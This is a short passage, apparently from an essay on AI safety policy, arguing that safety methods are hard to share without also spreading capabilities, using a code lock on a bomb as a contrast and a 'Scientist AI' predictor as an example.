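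The drawback of that caution is that the methods that are easiest to share may do the least to make a model safe. AI safety methods are also harder to separate from the dangerous technology than a code lock is. A method that makes an AI system more honest or better at following instructions usually also makes it more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The Scientist AI would pose the same problem, since a rival that learnt how to build an accurate predictor could use that predictor in an agent.
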